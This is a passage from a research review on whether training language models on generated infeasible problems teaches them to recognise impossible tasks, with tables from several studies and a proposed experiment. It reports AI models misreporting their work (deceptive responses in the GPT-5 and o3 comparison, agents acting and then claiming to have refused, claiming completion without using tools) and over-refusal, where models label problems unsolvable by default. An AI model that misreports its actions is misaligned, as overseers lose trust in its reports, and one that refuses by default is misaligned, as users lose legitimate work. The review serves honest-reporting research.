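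## Whether the skill carries over to infeasible problems from other sources

Developers who train a model on formulas and puzzles usually hope that it will also notice an impossible delivery schedule or a missing payment tool. Peng and colleagues are optimistic. They tested their models on two puzzles that were not in the training data, and concluded that generated instances teach a general habit of checking whether a problem has a solution before answering it.

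The sceptical view is that the model learns something narrower or cruder than a general ability to recognise infeasibility. It may learn patterns specific to the instance generator, which help little elsewhere. Even within the single task of minor embedding, a fine-tuned model's accuracy on infeasible instances fell by 23 points when the graphs changed. Or the model may become more inclined to call any problem infeasible. It would then recognise more infeasible problems of every kind, but also label more feasible ones impossible.

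### The 8-puzzle and Zebra Logic

The two unseen puzzles were the 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle, or 8-puzzle, and Zebra Logic, in which a player uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what each person owns. Peng and colleagues used 87 solvable and 100 unsolvable 8-puzzles, and 100 solvable and 100 unsolvable Zebra Logic puzzles. They averaged the results over four answers per puzzle.

| Model | 8-puzzle: solved | 8-puzzle: recognised as unsolvable | Zebra: solved | Zebra: recognised as unsolvable |
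|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 26.4% | 15.8% | 8.8% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 1.2% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.2% | 79.0% | 94.5% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.6% | 97.0% | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 28.9% | 98.0% | 48.0% | 91.0% |

Recognition of unsolvable puzzles rose for both trained models, but these figures don't measure how often the models called solvable puzzles unsolvable. The trained Qwen3-4B solved 8.8% of the solvable Zebra puzzles, so it could have wrongly called up to 91.2% of them unsolvable. A model that answered "unsolvable" to 87% of all Zebra puzzles, whatever the clues, could have had the same recognition and solve rates. The untrained model recognised 69.0% of the unsolvable puzzles and solved 2.0% of the solvable ones, so it seems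 more likely that it answered "unsolvable" by default than that it checked the clues.

The 8-puzzle is a better test than the Zebra puzzle because its unsolvable positions look just like its solvable ones. No single pair of tiles shows that a position is unsolvable, whereas an unsolvable Zebra puzzle may contain two clues that plainly conflict. The short proof that a position is unsolvable uses the parity of the number of out-of-order pairs of tiles. Listing every reachable position would also prove it, but the list would have 181,440 entries.

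A failed attempt is also weak evidence that a puzzle is unsolvable. The trained Qwen3-4B failed on about 74% of the solvable 8-puzzles, so in this test's mix of puzzles, a failure raises the chance that a puzzle is unsolvable only from 53% to about 61%.

The trained Qwen3-4B recognised unsolvable positions in only about 63 of 400 answers, so it hadn't learned to count out-of-order pairs reliably. It may have sometimes counted correctly, or it may have started to guess "unsolvable" on some positions, both solvable and unsolvable. The rate at which it wrongly called the 87 solvable puzzles unsolvable would help to distinguish these explanations.

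The low score doesn't refute the optimistic claim either. A model could habitually check for infeasibility and still not know the parity argument, which none of its training puzzles required. It would then find nothing and be right to say that the problem was beyond its capabilities.

### From mathematics to factual questions

Shi and colleagues report a much larger effect across domains, though with unanswerable questions instead of provably infeasible ones. They took the models trained with 10% unanswerable mathematics problems and tested them on 1,032 factual questions without answers, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of these, compared with 1% after the same training without unanswerable problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 70%, compared with 1%.

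Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on those questions. Good results on answerable mathematics don't rule out such behavior, because a model could learn to answer problems like those in its training and refuse anything unfamiliar.

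Qwen2.5-7B also refused a larger share of the factual questions than the 73% it refused of the unanswerable problems made in the same way as its training data. The factual questions may be easier to recognise as unanswerable, or the model may tend to refuse questions outside mathematics whether or not they are answerable. Testing it on a few hundred answerable factual questions would have shown which explanation was right.

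### Unsolvable planning tasks

Models without special training have much room to improve. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) made 100 block-stacking tasks, each with three to five blocks, unsolvable by adding a condition to the goal. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27% of these tasks as unsolvable. It returned an empty plan for 19% and a full but useless plan for 54%. Earlier models had recognised almost none.

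The o1-preview model recognised only 27% of the unsolvable tasks, but its infeasibility claims were trustworthy, since it made no false ones on 600 solvable tasks. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names of the actions and objects with random strings, the model recognised 16% of the unsolvable tasks (16 correct claims) but also called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible (69 false claims). With this many tasks, a gap of 4.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the 16% is very weak evidence that the model could tell unsolvable tasks from solvable ones.

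The four models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested had the opposite problem, as they rarely called any task unsolvable. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o solved 31 of 40 solvable planning tasks but recognised only 3 of 10 unsolvable ones. The best combination of model and method recognised 4 of the 10.

Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, didn't help, and none of the four models recognised any unsolvable task with it. When agents that could act step by step missed that a task was unsolvable, about nine in ten of those attempts ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold, so the agents were still trying to carry out the task when they failed.

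Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without built-in reasoning because researchers had designed the prompting methods for such models. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, for which there seem to be no published tests on formally unsolvable planning tasks. The closest results may be those on the 8-puzzle, which is itself a planning task. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, recognised almost all its unsolvable positions, but it's unclear how much of this was skill because we don't know how often they also called solvable positions unsolvable.

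### Agents that report impossible work

No published study seems to have trained a model on formal infeasible instances and then measured how it reports impossible work as an agent. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes training on informal tasks. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks were of three kinds:

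- Coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access.
- Questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or made to return errors.
- Requests with an important part missing, such as a question about an image that wasn't there.

OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or what the model had done.

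| Test | GPT-5 (reasoning) | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding | 17% | 47% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 11% | 61% |
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 9% | 87% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised (AbstentionBench) | 53% | 44% |

Improvements were large on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement was only nine points on AbstentionBench, a collection of underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions that resembles those tasks less. This fits the view that such training works best on problems like those in the training set. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5 without this training, so the comparison can't show how much of any improvement came from it.

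An agent can also get much better at stopping without any training. Cheng and colleagues split some of their agents in two, with one model planning the task and another carrying it out. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of the tasks with missing tools. When it only planned and another model carried out the task, the rate fell to between 2.6% and 4.1%. They suggest this helps because the planner has to list the required capabilities before either model calls a tool, which exposes what is missing.

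If so, the model could already recognise a missing tool and failed mainly because it did not routinely check for one. This gives some support to the optimistic claim, because teaching a model to check should be easier than teaching it a new ability. But the rate covers only infeasible tasks, so a planner that stopped too readily would also score well.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version that the agent should carry out and one in which it should refuse or ask for clarification. The two versions differ by one change to the request, the tools or the environment. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges its final message.

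Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, handled both the feasible and infeasible versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Within each model, success on the feasible version was, if anything, slightly linked to failure on the infeasible one (average correlation −0.10). Better problem-solving alone is therefore unlikely to fix these failures.

The models got both versions right in 67% of pairs on average when a tool was missing, their best result, but in only 33% when the request contained conflicting constraints. Formulas and linear programs train a model to find conflicting constraints, so any benefit from this training should appear first on those requests. In about 3% of the runs where the agent should have refused to act, it took the action and then claimed to have refused, so a test of honest reporting has to check what the agent did as well as what it said.

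### An experiment to decide between the two claims

A decisive experiment would train a model with one generator and test it on matched pairs from a different domain. The literal-flipping generator of Selsam and colleagues is a good source of training data, because its pairs leave few surface clues. The experiment would compare three copies of the same model, each trained for the same number of steps:

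1. The first copy trains on the pairs with correct labels and earns a reward for each correct verdict.
2. The second trains on the same pairs with shuffled labels. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to swap the two labels.
3. The third trains only on the feasible formulas and earns a reward for each valid assignment.

The second copy is trained on the same formulas and learns the same answer format, and half of its labels are still "infeasible". But its labels carry no information about feasibility, so any improvement in this copy must come from something else, such as a greater tendency to answer "infeasible".

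The third copy is necessary because training on solvable problems alone can improve a model's recognition of infeasible ones, as it did for Qwen3-4B in experiments by Peng and colleagues. If the first copy beat only the copy trained with shuffled labels, its advantage could come from any useful practice with formulas rather than from the infeasible instances.

#### Choosing the test pairs

Planning tasks would make good test pairs, since a program can prove that one version has no plan. Coding tasks could test how agents report a conflict. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses 20 small Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicts the specification. The agent must follow the specification, pass every test and leave the test file unchanged. This is provably impossible because the specification and the faulty test require different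 results for the same input. Correcting that test would give the feasible version of the pair.

The study also records whether the agent's report mentions the conflict and whether it claims that all the tests passed, since these outcomes matter to someone who relies on the report. The test tasks should be new, because models may have memorised answers from public benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues suspect this happened in their own tests. They checked 100 cases in which an agent seemed to have completed an infeasible task, and in 91 of them the model had given the final answer without calling any of the required tools.

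#### Separating skill from readiness

Reporting the rates of correct and false infeasibility claims together is essential, but the difference between them can still mislead. Suppose a model's internal signal that a problem is infeasible follows a bell curve and is, on average, one standard deviation stronger for infeasible problems than for feasible ones. If the model labels a problem infeasible only when this signal is very strong, it might correctly label 9% of infeasible problems and wrongly label 1% of feasible ones. With a lower threshold, the same model would correctly label 50% and wrongly label 16%. The difference would grow from 8 to 34 percentage points, although the model had become no better at telling the two kinds of problem apart.

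Researchers can avoid this by comparing the two members of each pair. They would ask the model for a verdict on each member many times and count the "infeasible" verdicts. A pair scores 1 if the infeasible member gets more of these, 0 if it gets fewer and 1/2 if they tie. A model that can't tell the two apart scores 50% on average, however readily it refuses. With 400 pairs, chance differences between two copies would rarely exceed seven points. Training each copy several times would show how much the results vary between runs.

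The two claims, with the sceptical one split into its two versions, predict different results in the new domain.

| What the correct labels taught | Correct infeasibility claims | False infeasibility claims | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of checking feasibility | Rise | Don't rise | Higher than both other copies |
| The generator's patterns | Little change | Little change | No higher than the other copies |
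| Readiness to refuse | Rise | Rise | No higher than the other copies |

Readiness to refuse could still be useful. A model that recognises 9% of unsolvable tasks and almost never wrongly calls a task unsolvable would probably benefit from a lower threshold for refusing. But a developer might achieve that with a different prompt or a separate planning step, without generating any infeasible formulas.

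If the result is positive, repeating the experiment with the generator of Gal and colleagues would help explain it. A model can classify that generator's formulas by spotting the planted core, a skill that doesn't help with planning or coding. If training on these formulas raised the pair score just as much, the benefit would not depend on having to work through difficult contradictions.

A negative result would also need a follow-up, because the model might have learned to reason about formulas without applying this to problems in ordinary language. To check, researchers could include small scheduling problems among the test pairs and also write them out as formulas. If the model recognised the infeasible schedules only when they were written as formulas, it would have the skill but not habitually apply it to problems in ordinary language.
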